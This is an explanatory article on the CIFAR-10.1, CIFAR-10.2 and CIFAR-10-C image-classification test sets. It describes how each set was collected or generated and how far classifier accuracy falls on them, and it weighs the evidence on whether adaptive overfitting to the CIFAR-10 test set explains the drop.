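# CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and CIFAR-10-C: what each test set measures and how it ranks image classifiers

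## What are CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and CIFAR-10-C?

CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and CIFAR-10-C are sets of small labelled pictures for testing image classifiers, which are programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. All three derive from CIFAR-10, a collection published in 2009 that became a standard way for researchers to compare their methods. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 contain new photographs, which two teams picked by repeating the procedure used to build CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10-C contains the original CIFAR-10 test photographs with computer-generated noise, blur, fog and other distortions. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 generally make more mistakes on these sets than on the original test pictures.

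### CIFAR-10 and the collection behind it

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10. It holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* gives the split as 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

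CIFAR-10 was originally meant for evaluating generative models, which learn to produce data resembling their examples, according to UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* (2021). Classification later became its main use, largely because its low resolution and manageable number of images make training fast, as *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) explains. By 2017 it was the second most common dataset at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, behind MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

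The pictures came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman assembled automatically. They took roughly 75,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them, and entered each noun into several internet search engines. Each search yielded some 1,000 to 2,500 images, which were stored at 32 by 32 pixels under the noun used in the search, called the image's keyword. The keyword is a poor guide to the content because search engines return many pictures with little connection to the query, and *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) calls it "a very unreliable label".

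CIFAR-10 was an attempt to extract a clean subset of Tiny Images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) describes how it was built. For each class, Krizhevsky's team listed keywords for specific kinds of the object, such as "Chihuahua" for dog. They paid students to select suitable images under those keywords, following written instructions. Each image had to contain one dominant, easily identified object of the class, from any viewpoint and at any scale. The team then checked the students' selections and removed near-duplicates, which showed the same object in the same pose with only small changes of crop, scale or colour.

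The keywords strongly affected which images ended up in CIFAR-10. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) matched every CIFAR-10 image to its exact copy in Tiny Images to find its keyword. The 25 most common keywords in each class cover more than 95% of the dataset. In the airplane class, "stealth bomber" is the most common keyword and "stealth fighter" is third. In the truck class, fire trucks are mostly red and look quite different from dump trucks. A few of the cats come from searches for "nougat" and "bedspread". The "airplane" label in CIFAR-10 therefore covers an unusual mix of aircraft, and a new test set full of ordinary airliners would pose a different problem under the same label.

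### What a test score measures

Training adjusts the numbers inside a classifier until its answers agree with the labels of the 50,000 training images. Most classifiers in this field are convolutional networks, which are neural networks that slide small learned filters across an image to detect the same local pattern wherever it occurs. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcut connections that add the input of a group of layers to that group's output, which makes networks with many layers easier to train.

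The test set consists of images that played no part in the training. For a classifier $f$ and a test set $S$ of images $x$ with correct labels $y$, accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly:

$$\text{acc}_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbb{1}[f(x)=y]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Clean accuracy is accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set, which is about 93% for a standard ResNet.

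The score on those 10,000 images matters mainly as an estimate of how the classifier would do on new images from the same distribution $D$. A distribution here is a process that produces labelled images, each with some probability. The estimate is sound if the test images are a random draw from $D$ and nobody has used them to choose the classifier.

The second condition is hard to meet with CIFAR-10 because researchers have tested many models on the same images, kept the settings that scored well and built on each other's best published methods. A method can therefore rank highly partly because it happens to suit those 10,000 images. This effect, in which repeated selection on one test set inflates test accuracy, is called adaptive overfitting.

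To separate the possible causes of a lower score on new images, Recht and colleagues write the difference between two error rates as a sum. Let $L_S$ be a classifier's error rate on the old test set and $L_D$ its error rate on the old distribution as a whole, with $S'$ and $D'$ for the new test set and the new distribution:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The term $L_S - L_D$ combines adaptive overfitting with sampling error in the original test set. The term $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$ is sampling error in the new test set, which is modest even when that set is small. With 2,000 images and an accuracy of 90%, a 95% confidence interval runs from 88.6% to 91.3%. The remaining term, $L_D - L_{D'}$, is the effect of the change in distribution. Only $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are observable, so one classifier's results are not enough to separate overfitting from a change in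 distribution.

Distribution shift is the name for such a change: a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. An out-of-distribution test set has the same classes as the training data but comes from a different process. Theory offers limited help in predicting the damage. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, cite the classical guarantee

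$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \leq d(D, D')$$

where $d$ is a distance between the two distributions, for example the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The inequality caps the change in accuracy. It does not fix its size below the cap, or even its direction, and for two collections of photographs nobody has a precise enough description of either distribution to calculate $d$ in the first place. Researchers therefore have to build a shifted test set and measure.

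### New photographs and altered photographs

CIFAR-10.1 is a replication test set, which Recht and his co-authors built by repeating CIFAR-10's collection procedure. Two of them took over the roles of the student who labelled images and the researcher who checked them, and worked through images that CIFAR-10 had left unused under the same keywords. The cleanest check on CIFAR-10 would have been a second test set split off at random from the original collection in 2009 and kept hidden for years, but they knew of none.

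They used Tiny Images again because any other source would have introduced its own differences, and because some objects had changed. A car photographed in 2018, for example, looks different from a car from the late 2000s. With the source and keywords matched, the main remaining difference was human judgement about which pictures are clear enough to include. CIFAR-10.2 varies that judgement again by using different annotators from those of CIFAR-10.1. Shangyun Lu, Bradley Nott and five co-authors collected its images from Tiny Images with a procedure similar to the original. The two replications are not fully independent, since Ludwig Schmidt belonged to both teams.

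CIFAR-10-C involves no new photographs and no new labelling. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs that imitate things that go wrong with real pictures, such as a camera moving during the exposure or frost on the lens. Their main benchmark applies these programs to ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and CIFAR-10-C is the small edition. If $C$ is a set of corruptions and $c$ is one of them, the quantity of interest is

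$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right]$$

or in words, the probability of a correct answer on a distorted image, averaged over the distortions. The label $y$ stays as it was, on the assumption that a blurred horse is still a horse. Averaging also distinguishes this from work on adversarial examples, where an attacker searches for the small change most damaging to one particular classifier.

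The two approaches differ most in what a researcher can learn from a classifier's errors. Each CIFAR-10-C image has an undistorted original, so if a classifier recognises the original but not the blurred version, the blur caused the error. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 have no such pairs, because their images are ordinary photographs chosen by much the same rules as the original CIFAR-10 images. Recht and colleagues concede that it is unclear which properties of their new images lower accuracy. However, their test is closer to the everyday situation in which someone takes more pictures. Distortions added by a program are deliberate and plainly visible, and some produce scenes that are rare in the original data. ImageNet, for instance, has few photographs of falling snow.

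Some other test sets differ from CIFAR-10 much more than the replications and CIFAR-10-C do. *CINIC-10 is not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (2018) introduced a set of 270,000 images in the CIFAR-10 format that combines CIFAR images with shrunken ones from ImageNet. The ImageNet images come from a different source than CIFAR-10's and were chosen by different people. STL-10, which also contains ImageNet images, has a monkey class instead of a frog class, so Miller and colleagues use only the nine classes it shares with CIFAR-10.

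| | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2018 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Makers | Recht and colleagues | Lu, Nott and five co-authors | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| Number of images | 2,021 or 2,000, depending on the version | 12,000 (10,000 for training, 2,000 for testing) | 950,000 (10,000 photographs × 19 corruptions × 5 severities) |
| Source | Tiny Images | Tiny Images | The CIFAR-10 test set |
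| What changed | The photographs and the people who selected them | The photographs and, again, the people who selected them | The pixels, by program |
| What stayed fixed | Image source, classes, resolution, labelling instructions, and closely the mix of keywords | Image source, classes, resolution, and closely the selection procedure | The underlying photographs, their labels and the resolution |

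CIFAR-10.1 comes in two versions of different sizes, which the machine learning library TensorFlow distributes as v4 and v6. Version 4 has 2,021 images and slightly underrepresents ships, and version 6 has exactly 200 images per class. CIFAR-10-C contains 95 versions of each of the 10,000 photographs in the original CIFAR-10 test set, so it has no more distinct scenes than that set.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

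Both replications depended on Tiny Images, a collection that is no longer available. In June 2020, Prabhu and Birhane published *Large image datasets*, an audit of large image collections. They found racist and misogynistic slurs among the Tiny Images keywords, with photographs of people filed under them. An automatic procedure had taken these words from WordNet along with all the other nouns. They also objected that nobody in the pictures had consented to their use, and cited the makers' estimate that 23% of the 79 million images contained people.

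Torralba, Fergus and Freeman answered with a public letter on 29 June 2020, which Fox News' *MIT pulls massive AI dataset over racist, misogynistic content* (2020) reported that week. They apologised, blamed the automated collection from WordNet and permanently withdrew the whole dataset. They rejected the milder remedy of deleting the offensive categories because there are 80 million images, so small that "it can be difficult for people to visually recognize its content", as quoted in The Next Web (2020). Even a manual inspection, if feasible, would not guarantee that all the offensive images were removed. They also asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete any downloaded copies, as quoted in Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels*.

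The smaller sets are still available. The UC Irvine ML Repository still lists *CIFAR-10*, with a note that its parent dataset has been retracted. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found no standard process for retiring a dataset in machine learning, and notes that retired datasets often still appear in published papers.

Another replication using the CIFAR-10.1 method would be difficult to build because it needs the unused images under each keyword, and those now exist only in copies whose owners have been asked to delete them. Recht and his co-authors printed the most common keywords for each class, and modestyachts' *CIFAR 10.2*, the online repository for that set, gives each image's keyword and its position in Tiny Images. But the positions are of little use without the collection. Entering the old keywords into a current search engine would return newer photographs,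 ranked by a different engine, so a drop in accuracy could come from the age of the pictures as easily as from the people selecting them. A replicator could use ImageNet instead, as CINIC-10 did, and accept a change of source.

CIFAR-10-C avoids most of this trouble because it is made from the CIFAR-10 test set, which is still available. A researcher who wants another distortion or a sixth severity level can write a program and apply it to the same 10,000 photographs.

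## How were CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 collected?

CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 images, which were chosen keyword by keyword from Tiny Images pictures not used in CIFAR-10, so that the mix of keywords nearly matched CIFAR-10's. CIFAR-10.2 has six times as many images.

### Tracing each image to its keyword

Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image to its keyword by comparing pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and the $\ell_2$ distance between two images $x$ and $x'$ is

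$$\|x-x'\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{3072}(x_i-x'_i)^2}$$

An exact copy is an image at distance zero.

They then kept only the 25 most common keywords in each class, 250 in all, partly because too many rare kinds of object would have made the new test set harder than the original. A classifier gains little in training from learning a kind of object that appears in only a few images, so it would make more errors on such a test set. The researchers could then have mistaken the extra errors for a sign of overfitting.

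The proportions matter too. CIFAR-10's mix of aircraft, for example, is unusual. Stealth bombers and stealth fighters together make up about a sixth of its airplanes, while images with the plain keyword "airplane" make up less than 1%. To preserve the mix, Recht and colleagues gave each keyword the same share of the new set as it has in CIFAR-10. Some of the shares they published are below, with the number of images each implies in version 4, which has 2,021 images.

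| Keyword | Class | Share of CIFAR-10 | Share of CIFAR-10.1 | Images in CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stealth bomber | airplane | 0.92% | 0.94% | 19 |
| airliner | airplane | 0.61% | 0.64% | 13 |
| airplane | airplane | 0.08% | 0.10% | 2 |
| tabby cat | cat | 1.78% | 1.78% | 36 |
| alley cat | cat | 0.30% | 0.30% | 6 |
| nougat | cat | 0.05% | 0.10% | 2 |
| bedspread | cat | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0 |

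One image is 0.05% of a set this small, so the match cannot be exact for rare keywords. The cats from "bedspread" have no counterpart in the new set, and a single extra picture doubles the share of "nougat". Errors of this size hardly matter. A more serious limit is that the quotas fix how many stealth bombers go into the set, but not which ones. A sharp side view and a distant speck both count as one stealth bomber, and the people looking at the pictures chose between them.

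### Selecting and checking the images

Two members of Recht and colleagues' team, called Author A and Author B in the paper, selected and checked the images. Author A took the role of the students who had selected the original images. The team built an interface that showed the CIFAR-10 images for a given keyword and then the remaining Tiny Images pictures for the same keyword, so Author A could see what the students had accepted before choosing new images. Author A also used the original instruction sheet, which, among other rules, excludes images with two objects of the class. CIFAR-10 also leaves out line drawings and cartoons, as *Do We Train on Test Data?* points out, although CIFAR-100, a later related dataset with 100 classes, contains some.

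Author A picked about 9,000 candidates, an average of 36 per keyword. Author B, acting as the researchers, reviewed them all and removed any that were unclear or seemed to break the instructions. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that some of these criteria are subjective. The review left a few keywords with too few images, so Author B reported them and Author A looked for more.

Author A had to examine every available picture for only one of the 250 keywords, "alley cat". Fewer than 180 of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images come from that keyword, while Tiny Images typically held 1,000 or more pictures per keyword. Hundreds of unused "alley cat" pictures must therefore have remained, yet barely enough of them were good to fill the keyword's final quota of six.

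The team deliberately gathered more candidates than it needed, 9,000 in all, and drew the final set of about 2,000 images at random from those that passed. The difference between the two numbers is therefore a poor measure of how strict Author B was.

A weakness of this stage is that one person made the first selection and one other person made the second. If Author A was slightly more willing than the students of 2009 to accept a dim or awkwardly cropped picture, that tendency affects the whole test set. The interface reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the accepted images do not show which ones the students rejected. Recht and colleagues recommend that future dataset makers give their annotators a standard test, such as labelling a common set of images, and publish the results. If such results existed from 2009, they could have compared Author A with the original students.

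### Why about 2,000 images

The original test set has 10,000 images, and two considerations led the team to settle for a fifth of that. One was statistical. If a classifier has accuracy $p$ on $n$ randomly drawn images, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 90%, this is 1.3 percentage points with 2,000 images and 0.6 points with 10,000. The team had decided in advance that only a gap well above one point between old and new accuracy would interest them, so the smaller set was precise enough.

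The other consideration in choosing the test set's size was the supply of good images. The students who selected images for CIFAR-10 in 2009 had first pick under each keyword. If they tended to take the clearest ones, the remaining images are less clear on average, and a larger new test set would have to include more doubtful ones. The new set was about 3% of the size of CIFAR-10, so it needed only a small share of the remaining images.

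This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Because the test set is small, its makers could avoid the worst of the remaining images, but they still had to choose from what the students had left. If the students did take the best pictures first, even 2,000 carefully chosen images from the remainder could be somewhat harder than the original.

### The near-duplicate rule

After drawing a sample with the right keyword shares, the team searched it for near-duplicates. The same photograph often appears on several websites with different crops or colour balances, and a search engine can return all the copies. If one copy is in the CIFAR-10 training set and another is in the new test set, a classifier can label the test copy correctly because it memorised the training copy.

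For each new image, a program listed the ten most similar images, and a person looked at them. Recht and colleagues measured similarity in two ways. The first was the $\ell_2$ distance also used in the tracing step, which works well for finding exact copies but can be large for two copies of the same photograph if one is shifted by a few pixels. The second was SSIM (structural similarity), which compares patterns of brightness and contrast in small patches.

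An image was removed if it showed the same object in the same pose as another image, even if it was stretched or shifted slightly within the frame. Images that differed by a rotation or a change of pose could both stay, such as two frames of one dog with its head turned in the second.

The team removed near-duplicates within the new set, along with new images that resembled any image in CIFAR-10's training or test set. They replaced each removed image with another candidate from the same keyword and checked again until no more replacements were needed.

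The makers of CIFAR-10 had also removed near-duplicates, but evidently by a looser standard. When Recht and colleagues applied their own rule to the original test set, they found that about 800 of its 10,000 images have a near-duplicate in the training set. *Do We Train on Test Data?*, by Barz and Denzler, reports only 325 duplicates, even though that count includes repeats within the test set. Either the two searches found different pairs or the two teams used different definitions of a duplicate. A classifier has practically seen such images in training, and CIFAR-10.1 should contain almost none of them. Recht and colleagues calculated that this can explain at most one percentage point of the difference in accuracy between the two test sets.

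Barz and Denzler repaired the original test set instead of collecting a new one. In their version, ciFAIR-10, they replaced the duplicates with other pictures from Tiny Images and kept everything else. Before accepting a replacement, they compared it by eye with its three nearest neighbours, which they found using the features a neural network computes from an image rather than the pixels. ciFAIR-10 removes the advantage of memorised copies, but it is of little use as a test for adaptive overfitting because about 97% of it is the old test set, including any images that researchers have tuned their models to over the years.

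### No classifiers until the set was finished

Recht and colleagues ran no classifier on the new images while collecting them, because its predictions could have influenced which images they kept. Suppose they had used a ResNet to flag possible labelling mistakes. They would have rechecked the images it got wrong and removed some as unclear, while keeping equally unclear images that it happened to get right. The ResNet's accuracy on the finished set would then have been too high, and probably that of similar networks too. An annotator who preferred images that fool classifiers would have made accuracy too low.

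Because the team kept collection separate from testing, the classifiers did not influence which new images were chosen. The new images did not influence the classifiers either, because the team mostly tested models whose code other researchers had already published. Recht and colleagues compare this to pre-registration, the practice in medicine and psychology of fixing a study's methods before seeing the data. The protection was strongest in the first round of tests, because since 2018 anyone has been able to tune a model on CIFAR-10.1, as researchers had long done on the original test set.

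### Versions 4 and 6

The procedure described so far produced version 4 (v4) of CIFAR-10.1. According to TensorFlow's catalogue, v4 is the first version on which the dataset's creators tested any classifier, and the main results in their 2018 paper come from it.

Only 8% of the images in v4 show ships, compared with 10% in CIFAR-10, because the team limited each class to 25 keywords. The 25 most common cat keywords cover almost all the cats in CIFAR-10, but ships are spread over a long list of keywords, from "passenger ship" and "pontoon" to "banana boat" and "liberty ship". The 25 most common ship keywords cover only about 7.4% of CIFAR-10. The team then scaled the shares up to fill the test set, which brought ships to about 160 images instead of 200.

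Version 6 corrects this. The team took the 50 most common keywords in each class and calculated a quota for each:

$$n_k = 200 \times \frac{\text{CIFAR-10 images in the class with keyword } k}{\text{all CIFAR-10 images in the class}}$$

For "stealth bomber" this gives about 18.4 images. They rounded the quotas to whole numbers, giving priority to the keywords with the largest fractional parts. The classes in v6 are therefore exactly balanced, as in the original test set.

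Version 6 is arguably slightly less independent, because the team made it to find out whether the shortage of ships had affected scores they already had. However, they followed a mechanical formula when making the change, which left little room to favour any model. The change also had little effect on the scores. The weaker classifiers score about 0.3 percentage points higher on v6, and the best one scores the same on both versions.

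Later papers tend to describe the set without giving a version number, and their descriptions mostly fit v6. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) calls the classes balanced, which is strictly true only of v6. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) gives the size as 2,000, which is weaker evidence because v4's 2,021 images also round to 2,000. But TensorFlow loads v4, which has too few ships, unless the researcher chooses another version. If two papers report accuracies on CIFAR-10.1 that differ by a few tenths of a point, the version alone could explain the difference.

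*Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* also attributes the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 partly to when the data was collected. This is misleading if it suggests that the CIFAR-10.1 photographs are newer. Author A selected them about nine years after the students selected theirs, but both selections came from Tiny Images, whose makers had downloaded the pictures before CIFAR-10 existed.

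The shared source creates a problem for anyone who trains on Tiny Images, because the training data can include test images. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) built a training set nearly ten times the size of CIFAR-10's by taking all the Tiny Images pictures under the relevant keywords, with no human checking. Those pictures included the CIFAR-10.1 images, so the paper had to remove every test image, and any picture similar to one, before training. It used CIFAR-10.1 instead of the original test set partly because cleaning by hand is less work for 2,000 images than for 10,000.

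### CIFAR-10.2

Lu, Nott and their co-authors introduced CIFAR-10.2 in the 2020 workshop paper *Harder or Different? A Closer Look at Distribution Shift in Dataset Reproduction*. Miller and colleagues attribute the distribution shift in CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 to changes in how the annotators filtered candidate images. Yair Carmon and Ludwig Schmidt worked on both papers.

The short account of how CIFAR-10.2 was collected omits the number of keywords, the quotas and the test for near-duplicates. The limit of 25 keywords and the inspection of ten neighbours are therefore details of CIFAR-10.1 and may not apply to CIFAR-10.2.

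CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 differ most clearly in size. CIFAR-10.1 is so small that researchers usually use it only for testing, whereas CIFAR-10.2 has 10,000 training images, enough to train a classifier that can then be tested on the original CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues did not need to do this in their experiments, so they used only the 2,000 test images in CIFAR-10.2.

The larger size of CIFAR-10.2 may have meant using less suitable images. Recht and colleagues kept their set small to avoid resorting to the least suitable of the remaining images, whereas CIFAR-10.2 has 12,000 images, a fifth as many as CIFAR-10. If it was collected with much the same keywords, it must have used more of the images that CIFAR-10 left over, and "alley cat" images had already run short for CIFAR-10.1, which is a sixth of the size. Using more keywords could have avoided this, but the set would then have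 matched CIFAR-10 less exactly.

Readers can check part of this by counting how often "stealth bomber" appears among the keywords in modestyachts' repository and comparing its share with the 0.92% in CIFAR-10. The repository also gives the positions of CIFAR-10.2 images in Tiny Images, so a researcher who still has the list of Tiny Images pictures used to train a model can look for those images in it. Finding near-duplicates would still require comparing the pictures.

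A similar check is advisable before training on CIFAR-10.2 and testing on CIFAR-10.1. Both teams chose from images left over from the same collection, so the same photograph could be in both sets. Recht and colleagues traced the keywords by searching for copies at distance zero, and the same search would find any exact repeats. Checking the 12,000 images in CIFAR-10.2 against the roughly 2,000 in CIFAR-10.1 takes about 24 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can finish quickly.

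## How far does accuracy fall on the new photographs, and is overfitting to blame?

Every classifier that Recht and colleagues tested lost accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, from about 3 percentage points for the best one to 15 for one of the weakest. Adaptive overfitting is an unlikely cause. Newer classifiers, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test set, lost less than older ones, and three of the networks lost no accuracy on other images from the original collection. A difference in which photographs people selected explains the drop better.

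### The accuracy drops

Recht and colleagues tested 30 classifiers in 2018 and added newer ones in 2019. The best was a PyramidNet trained with AutoAugment. A PyramidNet is a ResNet whose layers widen gradually, and AutoAugment searches for useful ways to alter the training images. Shake-Shake networks randomly mix the outputs of parallel branches during training, and Cutout blanks out a square in each training image. A Wide ResNet has more filters per layer than an ordinary ResNet, and ResNet-110 has 110 layers. The random-features classifier, an older approach, takes its 256,000 filters from random image patches, and training only adjusts how the classifier combines their outputs.

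| Classifier | Accuracy drop, points | Growth in error rate | Clean accuracy, % (95% interval) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, % (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 2.9 | 2.8× | 98.4 (98.1–98.6) | 95.5 (94.5–96.4) |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 4.1 | 2.4× | 97.1 (96.8–97.4) | 93.0 (91.8–94.1) |
| Wide ResNet | 6.2 | 2.5× | 95.9 (95.5–96.3) | 89.7 (88.3–91.0) |
| ResNet-110 | 8.3 | 2.3× | 93.5 (93.0–93.9) | 85.2 (83.5–86.7) |
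| Random features | 12.5 | 1.9× | 85.6 (84.9–86.3) | 73.1 (71.1–75.1) |

ResNet-110 does about as well on the new photographs as random features did on the old ones, a drop equal to several years of progress. More accurate classifiers lose fewer percentage points, but their error rates grow by a larger factor because they made so few errors on the old photographs. For some networks in the 2018 round, the error rate tripled.

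*Deephys* (2023) reports a drop of about 10% on CIFAR-10.2, close to what ordinary ResNets lose on CIFAR-10.1. It introduced a tool for inspecting individual units in a network, and found that they responded to nearly the same features in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. However, many of the CIFAR-10.2 images that the network misclassified were difficult or mislabelled. A mislabelled image counts as an error even when the classifier recognises the object correctly, so part of the drop may reflect errors in the test set.

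These results are now mostly of historical interest. Many current classifiers are first trained on a much larger image collection, which is called pretraining. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (2025) reports a clean accuracy of 98.6% for a pretrained vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports 98.0% for a large version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text. Both figures are close to the 98.4% that AutoAugment reached in 2018, but they are for the original test set, so we can't tell from them whether pretraining reduces the drop on CIFAR-10.1 or CIFAR-10.2. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) still gives the CIFAR-10.1 drop as 6 to 10 points for most classifiers. That range matches the ResNets of 2018, but the best network of that year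 dropped by less than 6 points.

Testing a pretrained model on the replications would also require some care. The test photographs come from Tiny Images, which was collected from the web, so a model pretrained on web images may have seen some of them at higher resolution.

### Three gaps

ResNet-110's error rate rose from 6.5% on the original CIFAR-10 test set to 14.8% on CIFAR-10.1. Recht and colleagues divide this 8.3-point increase into three parts. The adaptivity gap is the difference between a model's error on the original test images and its expected error on the distribution they came from, and it grows if researchers tune models on those images. The distribution gap is the difference in expected error between the original distribution and the new one. The third part is sampling error in the new test set.

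Sampling error cannot account for the drop. Even if ResNet-110's accuracy were at the bottom of its confidence interval on the original test set and at the top on the new photographs, the gap would still be 6.3 points. For the AutoAugment network, it would be 1.7 points.

### What adaptive overfitting would look like

Adaptive overfitting should get worse over time. A network published in 2018 builds on many earlier rounds of tuning against the same 10,000 images, so more of its advantage should be specific to those images. Each additional point of clean accuracy would then raise accuracy on new photographs by less than a point. In the extreme case, clean accuracy would keep rising while accuracy on new photographs did not improve.

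Recht and colleagues found that the gaps between classifiers are wider on the new images than on the old ones. The AutoAugment network is 4.9 points ahead of ResNet-110 on the old images and 10.3 points ahead on the new ones. Across all the classifiers, each additional point of clean accuracy corresponds to about 1.7 additional points on CIFAR-10.1. In the 2018 tests, adding Cutout to a Shake-Shake network raised clean accuracy by only 0.12 points but raised accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 by about 1.5. The confidence intervals for those two networks overlap on CIFAR-10.1, so this pair alone is weak evidence, but a Wide ResNet also gained more on the new images (2.2 points) than on the old ones (about 1).

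This argument is not conclusive, because better classifiers may also cope better with a change in distribution. Their adaptivity gap could then grow while their distribution gap shrank by more, and the total drop would still get smaller. Ruling this out requires a test that keeps the distribution fixed.

Cross-validation comes close to such a test. Recht and colleagues divided the 50,000 training images into five parts of 10,000. They trained each network on four parts plus the original test images, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. One of the three networks was a VGG, an older convolutional design without shortcut connections.

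| Test images | VGG | Wide ResNet | Shake-Shake with Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.1% |
| Five held-out parts (lowest to highest) | 93.5–94.0% | 96.0–96.5% | 97.2–97.4% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 84.9% | 89.7% | 93.0% |

These designs did about as well on the five held-out parts as on the original test images, or slightly better. They should have done worse if researchers had chosen them because they happened to suit those images. The held-out parts are not completely fresh, because researchers often set aside some training images to compare designs, but an adaptivity gap of several points should still have been visible.

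Recht and colleagues also checked for overfitting by retuning a VGG network's hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as how large a correction the network makes after each batch of images. If earlier researchers had fitted these settings too closely to the old test set, different settings should recover much of the accuracy lost on the new one. They tried a grid of 175 combinations of learning rate, dropout and weight decay. The best combination raised accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 from 85.3% to 85.8%, recovering a small part of an 8.3-point drop. Even that gain is probably an overestimate, because they chose the best combination by its score on CIFAR-10.1 itself.

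### Overfitting that affects every classifier equally

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out every form of adaptive overfitting. If any tuning on the test set, however slight, lowered a classifier's accuracy on new data by about three points, later classifiers would lose no more than earlier ones and would keep their full lead. They think detecting this effect would probably require a new test set drawn from exactly the original distribution.

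The cross-validation results are evidence against a uniform penalty of that size, and so are the experiments in which Miller and colleagues tested about a thousand classifiers on CIFAR-10.2. Their collection included networks partway through training, networks trained on as little as 1% of the images, and old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding similar training pictures. Nobody would have selected a half-trained network for its test score, so if the well-known published designs carried a special penalty, they should fall below the trend set by these other classifiers. Miller and colleagues found that all the classifiers follow the same trend.

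Data science competitions on Kaggle allow a more direct comparison, because teams see their scores on a public leaderboard while the organisers keep other data private. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a study by Roelofs and colleagues in which the public ranking predicted the private one very well, even with thousands of teams competing. The rankings would still match if every team's score fell by the same amount on the private data, but *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that a meta-analysis of many competitions also found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

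*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison on the test set. It also cites a sweep of up to 10,000 random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting values and the order of its training images. Most seeds gave similar accuracy, but unusually good ones were easy to find. A researcher who reports only the best seed can therefore gain a little on the test set without improving the method.

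### Why the test set lasted so long

The lack of overfitting is surprising in light of the theory. If researchers fix $k$ classifiers in advance and test them all on $n$ images, the largest error in any of the estimated accuracies is on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}}$$

If researchers choose $k$ classifiers without looking at their scores on a test set of $n$ images, the largest error in the measured accuracies is on the order of $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 images, this is about 2.6 percentage points. If they choose each new classifier based on earlier scores, the error can grow to the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, or about 32 points. Both figures ignore constant factors, but error growing at the second rate would make CIFAR-10 scores uninformative after a few thousand tests.

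One explanation is that researchers make only limited use of test results. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for competitions, where it limits how much entrants can learn from their scores by considering only whether an entry improves on the best one so far. Researchers may unintentionally follow a similar rule, because they build on record-setting methods and largely ignore the rest. Most test results would then have no influence on later designs, which gives researchers less opportunity to exploit chance features of the test set.

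A second explanation is that researchers test only a narrow range of the classifiers that neural networks could in principle represent. They use similar training algorithms on the same 50,000 images and discard networks that fail to fit them. The remaining classifiers may be too alike for any of them to be far more accurate on the test set than on new images from the same distribution. Recht and colleagues had little evidence to favour either explanation, though they noticed that the convolutional networks shared many errors.

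Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how alike classifiers are. They define the similarity of two classifiers as the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. If the classifiers have error rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and make their mistakes independently, their similarity is

$$\mu_1\mu_2 + (1-\mu_1)(1-\mu_2)$$

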